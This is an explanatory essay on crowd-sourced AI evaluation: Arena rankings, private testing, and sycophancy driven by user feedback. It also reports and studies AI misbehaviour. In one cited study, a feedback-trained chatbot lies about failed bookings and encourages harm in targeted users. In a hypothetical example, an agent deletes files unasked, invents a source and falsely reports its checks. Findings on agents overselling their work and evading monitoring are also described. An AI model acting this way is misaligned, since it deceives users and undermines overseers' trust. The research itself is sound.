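A Bradley–Terry score shows which answers people prefer, but not whether they find any of them acceptable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracked votes on unchanged models. In fourteen pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Across all the unchanged pairs, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to please, but a ranking based on relative strength could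 not show this.

A score also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose one model writes plain answers and another adds emoji and tables. Of every 100 users, 82 find the decorated answers slightly nicer. The other 18 use screen readers, which read every symbol aloud, and find the decorated answers useless. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, the second model wins 82 to 18 and leads by 263 points.

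Suppose these users could rate their satisfaction from 0 to 1. The majority gives the plain model 0.8 and the decorated one 0.9, while the minority gives the plain model 0.9 and the decorated one 0. The plain model has the higher average, at 0.82 against 0.74. It still loses the vote heavily, because a vote for a slight improvement counts as much as a vote against a useless answer.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study this problem using social choice theory, the mathematics of combining people's preferences. In their model, people sometimes vote against their own preference, but less often when it is strong, so vote totals contain some information about strength of preference. A number called β sets how reliably people vote for the answer they prefer. When β is 5, a user who rates one answer 0.1 higher than the other votes for it about 62% of the time, and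 a user who rates it 0.9 higher does so about 99% of the time. The second preference is nine times as strong, but it raises the vote share above 50% by only about four times as much.

This helps the screen-reader users, but the decorated model still wins 51% of the votes and leads by about 9 points, slightly more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage as "distortion", which is the best available average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction from the chosen option, in the worst case. The ratio in the screen-reader example is only 1.1. But with β at 5 and one vote per person, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 when there are many options. Collecting more votes would not help, because populations with very different feelings can produce the same totals. Their bounds imply that a Bradley–Terry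 ranking has a higher distortion than 2.5, though never above about 6.4 if the pairs are drawn independently.

They also warn that the distortion could be unlimited when pairs are chosen unevenly in some ways, a concern for Arena because it shows new and highly ranked models more often. Arena's reweighting should reduce that danger. These are worst cases, and the proofs do not show how often real rankings come close to them. A 2026 follow-up, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, is listed in the references of *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) and has the more reassuring subtitle "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

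*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) also tried to measure disagreement among Arena's actual voters, by calculating a separate ranking for each of 115 active users and comparing it with the overall one. The average correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 with Elo, the chess rating system that Arena used before it.

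Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most individuals. But some of these users had cast as few as 25 votes, far too few to rank up to 20 models reliably, so much of the apparent disagreement may be noise. The large gap between the results of two methods applied to the same votes also suggests noise. Their result does show that individual voters can rarely learn from Arena which model they would like best.

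Arena shows more than one ranking mainly by dividing the questions into categories. Its changelog lists separate rankings for expert questions and for eight occupational fields, including medicine, law and software. A doctor can see which models win on medical questions, but if patients and doctors want different answers to the same question, the medical ranking merges their votes into one score.

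## What happens when user votes select or train a model

A company can use votes to decide which version of a model to release, or it can train a model on them so that whatever users reward becomes more common in its answers. Either way, the company starts aiming for votes. This invites the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

### Llama 4 Maverick

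When Meta launched its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena. The announcement, quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, credited the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version Meta released to the public.

The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version later ranked 32nd. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head battles, which showed that it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It fell only to fifth place under style control, LMArena's adjustment for length and formatting, so the adjustment seems to have accounted for little of the gap between the two versions.

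LMArena complained that Meta should have disclosed that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a different accusation, that the company had trained on test questions. When Yann LeCun later left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that LeCun had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

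Nobody rigged the votes. People really did prefer the chatty version, but they couldn't download the model they had voted for.

### Private tests on Arena

Later the same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies routinely used Arena to privately choose between versions of their models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes Aya and competes on Arena. They acknowledge that their experience of submitting models there prompted the study.

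"The Leaderboard Illusion" combined records of about 2 million Chatbot Arena battles, in which users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The records ran from January 2024 to April 2025 and covered 243 models from 42 companies and labs. Arena's published records leave out unreleased models, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes name the wrong maker, so the counts are approximate. On this evidence, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main site before Llama 4's release, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google tested 10, and the small company Reka tested one. The researchers found no private versions from academic labs.

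Arena gave each company its results privately and published a score only for the version the company released. A company with 27 results could pick the best and not disclose the other 26.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company submits five identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,500. Different voters judge each copy on different questions, so the measured scores vary: 1,492, 1,497, 1,500, 1,503 and 1,508. They average 1,500, but the company publishes only the highest, 1,508. The extra eight points are luck, and the highest score tends to rise as the company submits more copies.

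The error depends on how many votes each copy of the model gets. With 3,000 votes against well-matched opponents, an Arena score is typically off by about 6 points either way. The best of 10 identical copies would then score about 10 points too high on average, and the best of 50 about 14.

New votes reduce this error, because the winning copy's luck in the first votes doesn't carry over to later ones. If the copy collects another 3,000 votes after release and Arena pools the two sets, the error falls from 14 points to 7. After 27,000 new votes, it is about one point.

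Real versions of a model are not identical, however. Suppose ten versions differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, the top version would score about 32 points above the average one. About 29 of those points would remain however many new votes were collected, because voters like that version more than the average one, and the other 3 are due to luck.

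### What Arena and its critics still dispute

Arena replied with its own simulation, using real votes. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the rough calculation above. The gain shrank to zero as new votes came in.

Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from their simulation. In one place their text gives a gain of about 100 points for testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points for testing twenty. These figures can't both be right, because testing more versions should never reduce the gain. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed, and that they mixed luck with real differences between versions. It adds that finding the best version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

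Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the live site as a test. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error, roughly 20 points each way, overlap. The difference is ordinary noise, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose which result to publish can exploit noise. Two different candidates for Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their margins barely overlap, and luck is a less convincing explanation for a 38-point gap.

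Arena has the stronger argument about luck, but the two sides still disagree about the larger, lasting gain from choosing the version that voters prefer. In a statement on X reported by The Decoder, Arena argued that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Singh and colleagues think it favours companies that can afford many attempts and pushes models towards whatever appeals to Arena's voters in particular. More votes can't settle this, because it depends on how far one trusts the voters' taste. The Maverick episode gives some reason for doubt, since the voters evidently liked emoticons.

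They also disagree about fairness. Arena says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply Arena promised to "explicitly state" in future that everyone could test several versions, which suggests its earlier policy had not made this clear.

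In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed that Arena's first replies avoided the question of unpublished scores. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model with the number of versions its maker had tested and all their scores. Singh and colleagues asked for something similar, plus a limit on private versions, for example three at a time. Publishing the scores would take little effort and would let readers judge how much selection had affected a result.

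### Who gets the questions and votes

Companies also learn from what people type into Arena. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it. Companies whose models were hosted by someone else had to rely on public data or ask Arena for a share, which was limited to 20% of the battles involving their models. Companies can collect more prompts by adding private versions of their models. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

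Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 models with downloadable weights, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source models. Arena objected that an earlier calculation had undercounted open models, and put their share at 40.9%. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides now nearly agree on the total. The dispute is about how little of that share each open model receives. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while the highest daily rate for a Reka model was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

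Old questions are useful because people repeat them. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To see how much a company could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
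|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data more than doubled the score on ArenaHard and slightly lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena, and an AI judge compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Arena replied that ArenaHard contains no human votes, so its results are not evidence about a model's Arena score. Singh and colleagues note that the ArenaHard and Arena rankings have a correlation of 98.6%. But that figure comes from models in general and may not hold for a model trained on Arena-style questions. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at such questions without learning more about anything else. Whether that is overfitting or simply serving users well depends on how closely Arena's questions resemble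 what other people ask.

The study's last criticism is that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort scores because the Bradley–Terry method compares models through their shared opponents. If visitors ask more coding questions after a model has left, its old results no longer show how it would do today, yet they still affect the scores of every model it played. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the final order of the others.

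### Arena's rules since then

LMArena accepted some of this criticism. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it committed to listing retired models publicly from 15 June 2025 and to releasing all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July.

Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, directly address what happened with Maverick. A company can still get a leaderboard score shortly before a model's general release, but it must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, release the model within two weeks, and give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the public version differs, Arena removes the score until it can retest the model.

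Arena has also broadened the "preliminary" label for scores from anonymous testing. It first proposed the label only for companies that tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label now applies to every anonymously tested model, but the rule no longer specifies how many new votes a model needs before the label is removed.

These changes address lucky scores and swapped models, but not selection itself. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later edition of the rules, companies may still privately test several versions of a model, and only they see the results. Arena still shares conversations from these tests to help companies improve their models. Up to 80% of battles can include an unreleased model, so visitors comparing chatbots may well be helping a company choose its next model.

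### The thumbs that helped to make ChatGPT flatter people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was very sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

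In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a more technical account on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

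An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the cat owner tells ChatGPT about a plan to shut the cat and the new dog in one room until they get along. A frank answer that advises against the plan gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.3 from the thumbs reward. An answer that praises the plan gets 0.6 from the main reward and 0.9 from the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward counts for a fifth as much as the main reward, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.86 to 0.78. If it counts for half as much, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.05 to 0.95, and training pushes the model towards praise even though the frank answer still scores higher on the main reward.

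It is uncertain how much the thumbs reward contributed to the problem. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and added newer data. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and neither account includes a test of the same update without the thumbs reward.

OpenAI's pre-release checks had mostly looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval.

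The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of quick approval that the model had just learned to win. If users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour flattery in training, they will probably favour it in testing too. Votes were used both to train the update and to select it, so the selection step could not correct the flattery learned in training.

Most of OpenAI's remedies allow evidence other than votes to stop a release. The company promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and to let interested users try some models in an early "alpha" phase. The alpha phase would bring in more volunteers, but they could explain what bothered them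 instead of only giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### An earlier warning from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could go wrong, five months before the GPT-4o update. The study used AI models to simulate the human users.

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between answers, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one answer. The researchers therefore used KTO, which learns from separate collections of good and bad examples. They had a small Llama model talk to the simulated users, trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and then repeated the cycle with the new model.

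In one scenario, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give it lower ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It also learned to agree strongly with extreme political opinions. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had behaved well in nearly all the scenarios.

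The most troubling result came when the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details about their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that looks at average ratings could easily miss this, since the other 98% of users would notice nothing wrong.

The attempted fixes only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy scenario, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using an AI judge to filter out harmful conversations often helped more. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling. The harmful models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often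 did not change.

Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so their experiments can't show how often real people do. They also acknowledge that one scenario, in which users who took harmful advice ended up pleased with it, was unrealistic. The study is still good evidence of how training on such feedback affects a model. They found the same pattern in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

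### What Meta learned from hearts

Meta has since published results from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether someone would put a heart on an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. Hearts were most common in areas such as personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversations, and people often used them to say goodbye.

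The researchers chose hearts partly because they predicted whether people would come back. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to send hearts and to return.

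They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed in the weight they gave to hearts. Rewards for helpfulness and safety, learned from trained annotators, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. If the rate started at the usual 0.1%, the larger increase amounts to about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

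The model's tone became more positive and "bubbly". When hearts were given too much weight in training, it also began ending its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often send a heart when they say goodbye. The reward model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals of dangerous requests, because people rarely send a heart in response to a refusal. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the model kept its helpfulness and safety, but their detailed results show that both scores fell, and that helpfulness fell further as hearts were given more weight.

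The reward model was more reliable for evaluating chatbots than for training them. Across ten chatbot versions that Meta had not trained to earn heart reactions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in real users' reactions. That makes it useful for spotting a version that people will dislike. The correlation is much weaker evidence about models trained to score well on the reward model, because that training can exploit its flaws.

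By March 2026, Meta was more cautious in at least one product. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how the company improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found this data noisy even after heavy filtering, and said it was still an open research question how to use it well in reinforcement learning.

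The main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. Meta used two of the user signals, thumbs-up and continued conversation, only to help choose good examples for the model to imitate. The team also filtered out comparisons in which the answers differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model would not simply learn to rely on those differences.

Meta's goal, however, was still engagement. Annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and Meta judged each new version by how much people used it. Seven of the eight versions it tested after launch increased use, and the best raised one measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. Removing thumbs votes from the main reward makes superficial tricks less likely, but it doesn't show that people are better off for chatting longer.

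*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several things a user may do, some soon and some later. Developers can then see which behaviour a model is exploiting and count it as a negative. For example, if an answer wins hearts but makes people less likely to return, developers can see the conflict, which predicting hearts alone would hide. They still have to decide which behaviours are good signs, because a person who comes back every night may be well served or may have become dependent on the chatbot.

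## Volunteers' conversations as material for safety tests

Votes, hearts and return visits record how people react to a model. A full conversation can also show what the model did, including things the user never noticed. Arena and other groups now search recorded sessions for harmful or dishonest behaviour, including those where nobody voted.

This is most useful for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An agent combines a model with a "harness", software that lets the model use tools such as a web browser or a file system. Agents are now harder to evaluate because people give them a much wider range of tasks, and more difficult ones (Arena, 2026).

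Suppose the cat owner asks an agent to sort a folder of vet bills and pet photos and to add a feeding plan for the two animals. The agent deletes 40 photos that it takes for duplicates. It makes up the feeding plan and credits it to the vet. It reports that it checked every file, though it opened only a few. The owner sees a tidy folder and a confident message, and would probably vote for this agent.

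### The Arena Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced the Arena Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. It looks for three kinds of failure, and the agent in the example commits all of them:

- **Unauthorised action:** doing something the user has not permitted, such as deleting the photos.
- **False attribution:** crediting something to the wrong source, such as the feeding plan to the vet.
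- **Deceptive completion:** giving a misleading account of finished work, such as claiming to have checked every file.

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones. But Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they hadn't done.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a smaller study posted on the forum LessWrong, gives an idea of how common such failures are. It used AI judges to check 8,600 real transcripts of agents writing software. The judges looked for agents that oversold their success, for example by declaring unfinished work done, and for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of the sessions from SWE-chat,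 a public dataset. At a rate of 1.8%, 90,000 sessions would contain about 1,600 failures.

In Arena's index, failures become more common as conversations get longer. This may be only because a longer session has more steps at which something can go wrong. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it will fail at least once in about 10% of ten-step sessions and 39% of fifty-step sessions. Only a rising failure rate per step would show that the agent was getting worse as a session goes on. For the user, though, the risk over the whole session may matter more.

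Small differences between models' failure rates are unreliable even with this much data. If the 90,000 sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A failure rate of 2% would then have a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way, so it would be hard to distinguish from a rate of 2.3%.

Combining several kinds of failure into one score also hides information. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a related ranking, combines four signals from agent sessions: task completion, users' praise and complaints, how well the agent takes direction, and how reliably it runs computer commands. In November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first at completing tasks but third overall, while Claude Fable 5.2 ranked second at completing tasks and led the overall ranking by 107 points. Similarly, two models could have the same alignment score if one often exaggerated its work and the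 other occasionally deleted files, a difference that would matter to someone without backups.

There is some evidence that a single score is still meaningful. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and scheming, and found that models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, with a general factor explaining much of the variation. But the study used invented scenarios, and the pattern may be different in everyday work.

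### The December safety ranking

A safety ranking published on 3 December 2026 is based on 735 dangerous requests taken from 180,000 real conversations. Fifteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each received every request five times, producing 55,125 answers. An automated grader judged whether each answer complied with the request. On average, the models complied about 15% of the time.

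The Alignment Index examines what agents did in their original sessions. The December ranking takes only the requests from real use and reruns them under controlled conditions. This makes comparisons between models fairer because every model gets the same requests, but it leaves out the rest of the original situation.

Repeating each request is useful because a model may refuse it once and comply the next time. A model with an average compliance rate of 15% might always comply with 15% of the requests and never with the rest. Another model with the same average might have a 15% chance of complying with any request on each attempt, so someone who asked five times would succeed about 56% of the time. The second model would give much less protection against a persistent user.

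People also need to know whether a model answers harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that only measures compliance with harmful ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a safety index that measures both. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

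The requests came from real people, but 735 out of 180,000 is not a reliable estimate of how often people ask for dangerous things, because whoever builds such a set has to decide what counts as dangerous and may drop duplicates. The average is also for open-weight models without the extra filters that a company might add to its own chatbot.

### What real use adds to invented tests

Real sessions give the model less reason to suspect a test. Models can sometimes recognise an artificial scenario and behave better than they otherwise would. The LessWrong post gives this as a reason to study natural misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the same problem. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

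Real users also create situations that a test writer might not think of. They change their minds halfway through a task, give vague permission, or keep their only copy of something in a folder called "old". An agent that follows a clear instruction not to delete anything may still delete the wrong file when told to "tidy this up".

Recorded sessions also let researchers calculate how often agents misbehave. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list proves that such cases occur and helps researchers study how they happen, but it can't be used to calculate their frequency because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions took place.

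Researchers still need invented tests for rare disasters, because volunteers may not supply any examples. If an agent did something catastrophic once in 100,000 sessions, 90,000 sessions would have about a 41% chance of containing no example. A researcher who wants to know how an agent behaves when it could hide a serious mistake can write that scenario and run it a thousand times.

### Where recorded sessions can mislead

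Volunteers choose their own tasks, and people who try out agents on Arena probably differ from office workers who use an agent every day. Task choice can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two equally reliable models each fail 1% of short tasks and 5% of long ones. If 80% of the first model's tasks are short, it will fail 1.8% of the time. If only 40% of the second model's tasks are short, it will fail 3.4% of the time and look almost twice as bad.

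The LessWrong post warns that its comparisons between models are unreliable because each model had a different, non-random set of sessions. Assigning models to tasks at random would solve this problem. Arena describes the scores on its agent leaderboard as "causal", meaning they should reflect what the model itself contributes. But even a perfectly fair comparison would measure performance only on the kinds of task that Arena's visitors bring.

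Automated judges are another source of error. Few organisations could pay people to read tens of thousands of long sessions, but even a few mistakes by an automated judge can badly distort the measured rate of a rare failure. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sessions contain a failure, and a judge flags 180 of them along with 2% of the good sessions, which is another 196. The reported failure rate is then almost 3.8%, nearly double the true 2%, and more than half of the flagged sessions are fine.

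Judges may also favour particular models. Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. For example, if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the same model acting as judge would choose them 68% of the time. Arena studied preferences, and personal taste has less influence when a judge applies a precise definition of "unauthorised". The finding is still a good reason to use judges from several companies and to check a sample by hand, as *Pressure Reveals Character* did when it compared its AI scores with human judgements.

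Users won't reliably catch what the judges miss. The cat owner would have no reason to complain about photos they didn't know were gone. An agent that lies convincingly about finishing a task may even rank higher when the ranking counts praise and complaints, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation earned better ratings by lying about a failed booking. A judge that reads the full record can notice that the agent never opened the files. But if the agent invented a quotation from a phone call with the vet, the judge couldn't tell from the record that it was invented.

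Arena says its index measures how well models act "in line with human intent", which is narrower than considered judgement. If the cat owner asks an agent to order a month's worth of food for side-by-side feeding and it does exactly that, the session contains no failure, even if the owner later regrets the request.

### What visitors agree to

Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), browsing the website counts as agreeing to the terms. Users keep ownership of what they type and of the answers they get, but they give Arena a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy, publish and "derive revenue or other remuneration" from both. Any account settings Arena offers may limit this licence. The companies behind the models may also use the content to improve their products, and may not have to keep it confidential.

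Someone who regrets sharing a conversation can therefore do little to take it back. The ShareLM browser extension, by contrast, gives users a day to delete private chats before they are shared.

Arena shares conversations in public research datasets and in private evaluations with AI companies, after removing details that link them to a person. It publishes data such as prompts, votes and the pairs of models, but not full conversation logs, for privacy and other reasons. It also collects prompts for research from visitors who choose their own model and never cast a vote that counts.

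Removing a name from a record doesn't always make it anonymous. A prompt that mentions a village, its only vet and a cat with a rare disease may identify the owner to any neighbour who reads it. Arena advises people to leave out sensitive information. Under Arena's *Privacy Policy*, the company may combine what it knows about users with information from public records, social media and commercial data providers.

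Agents make that advice much harder to follow. In October 2026, Arena began letting users connect Gmail, Google Drive, calendars and other services to its agents. The terms, last updated in March, treat material from linked accounts as the user's own content, so the same broad licence appears to cover it unless a feature has separate terms. They also forbid users from submitting personal information such as medical or financial details. Few inboxes would meet this rule, and the friends and colleagues who wrote the emails have not agreed to the terms.

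### A business funded by the companies it ranks

Arena began as a university research project and is now known mostly for its free rankings, but it makes its money from paid evaluations. The paid service, launched in September 2025, gives AI companies and other businesses detailed analysis based on the activity of Arena's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that annualised revenue, a recent pace projected over a full year, had reached $100 million, or about $8.3 million a month. That was more than three times the level in December. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay according to use, so the income could fall quickly if they bought fewer tests.

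In October, the same day it introduced the Alignment Index, Arena announced a $200 million investment that valued the company at $3.1 billion, or 31 times its annualised revenue in June. Sacra's *Arena Early Revenue from Labs and Enterprises* infers from the speed of growth that the early money came from a small number of leading AI labs and large businesses. If this analyst's estimate is right, losing one or two customers could hurt Arena badly.

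Arena has a conflict of interest, as is plain from the title of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena replies that it has "structural neutrality". Its chat ranking does have some protection, since the votes are blind and outsiders can recalculate the results, so a customer can't get a better score simply by paying Arena more.

But Arena still decides which votes to filter out, which adjustments to make and how many private versions a company can test. It has even more discretion over the Alignment Index, because it also has to define a failure and choose the judge. Without full logs, outsiders can't check whether a particular session deserved its label. None of this is evidence that Arena has favoured a customer. Independent auditors with access to a random sample of sessions could give better assurance than a promise of neutrality.

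Arena has also used its visitors' votes to train models. In October 2026 it described a method that combines human preferences with written criteria, trained on 5 million votes on pairs of images. The method lifted FLUX.2-dev, an image model, to second place on Arena's live ranking. Training on Arena's votes is a good way to score well with Arena's voters, so the ranking is weaker evidence of how much other people would like the new images, though they may well like them more.

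### Should the volunteers be paid?

The licence visitors grant is royalty-free, so they have no claim to a share of the revenue. They can't sell their votes elsewhere either, because the terms prohibit anyone from paying or accepting compensation for them. That rule protects the ranking from bought votes, but it also means Arena can profit from votes that visitors must give for free.

The strongest argument for calling this unpaid labour is that Arena's product depends on it. AI companies pay Arena because its visitors bring real tasks, and a paid panel large enough to replace them would be expensive. OpenAssistant's volunteers were also unpaid, but anyone could use the whole dataset they produced. Arena's visitors produce a public ranking and some public data, along with analysis that only customers see.

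Most visitors, however, are not doing a job. The cat owner wanted help with a folder and would have asked some chatbot anyway. Visitors also use the models for free, which can save them a fair amount of money. Arena lists a median cost of $33.11 for a coding task with Claude Fable 5.2, though only one cent with GPT-6 Luna on its low setting.

Sharing the money equally would give most people little. If Arena divided a full year's revenue at the June rate among the 82 million votes it has collected, it would pay about $1.22 per vote, before deducting its costs. Paying per vote would also encourage people to click quickly and often, which would damage the product.

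Public funding, as at compar:IA, avoids part of the problem because no company's investors profit directly from owning the site. A commercial arena could still ask for clear consent before using a session in a safety test, let people withdraw that consent later, and show them what the test found. The cat owner might care more about learning that the agent had deleted 40 photos than about receiving $1.22.

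## What points, credits and game play do to the feedback

Arena's visitors get only free use of the models in return for their votes. Other schemes add a small reward, such as points, a rank or credits worth a few cents, or turn the task into a game. This can attract people who would not otherwise have helped. It also changes how they work, in ways that depend on what earns the reward.

Google's Crowdsource app, whose users label pictures, translate phrases and rate answers, gives points for every answer, such as one for rating a response and eight for a translation. It adds more points later if other users give the same answer. Someone who only wants points should therefore answer as fast as possible, because the basic points reward volume, and guess what most people will say, because the extra points reward agreement.

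When players earn points for matching each other's answers, they can gain by misreporting their opinions. Someone who finds a joke cruel but expects others to laugh earns more by calling it funny. If many people reason this way, the data will show more agreement than really exists. This is not a problem for questions such as whether a picture contains a cat, where the honest answer is also the best guess at what others will say.

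| What earns the reward | Example | What someone who wants only the reward should do |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a lot | Ranks in Old Weather, where volunteers copy out ships' logbooks | Work fast and spend no time on difficult cases |
| Agreeing with others | The extra points in Google's Crowdsource | Guess the most popular answer |
| Later approval by others | OpenAssistant's points for well-ranked answers | Write whatever reviewers will like at a glance |
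| Enjoying the task itself | LIGHT, a fantasy role-playing game | Do the most entertaining thing, and leave when it gets dull |

Few volunteers are this calculating. But a scheme that pays cash will attract more people who are.

### Yupp's scratch cards

Yupp, a chatbot site that opened to the public in June 2025, paid its users in credits they could exchange for money. It worked much like Arena, except that users also gave reasons for their choices. Bankless' *Yupp* reports that the company raised $33 million in a first funding round led by the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm a16z. The startup newsletter Failory reports that Yupp had more than 1.3 million users and that several AI labs were paying for the data.

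A prompt cost 50 credits by default. After voting, the user scratched a digital card to reveal a random number of credits, usually between 0 and 250 according to Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*. A thousand credits were worth a dollar. Users could withdraw at most $10 a day and $50 a month. They first had to collect a minimum balance, which Tom's Guide gives as 5,000 credits and Bankless as 6,000.

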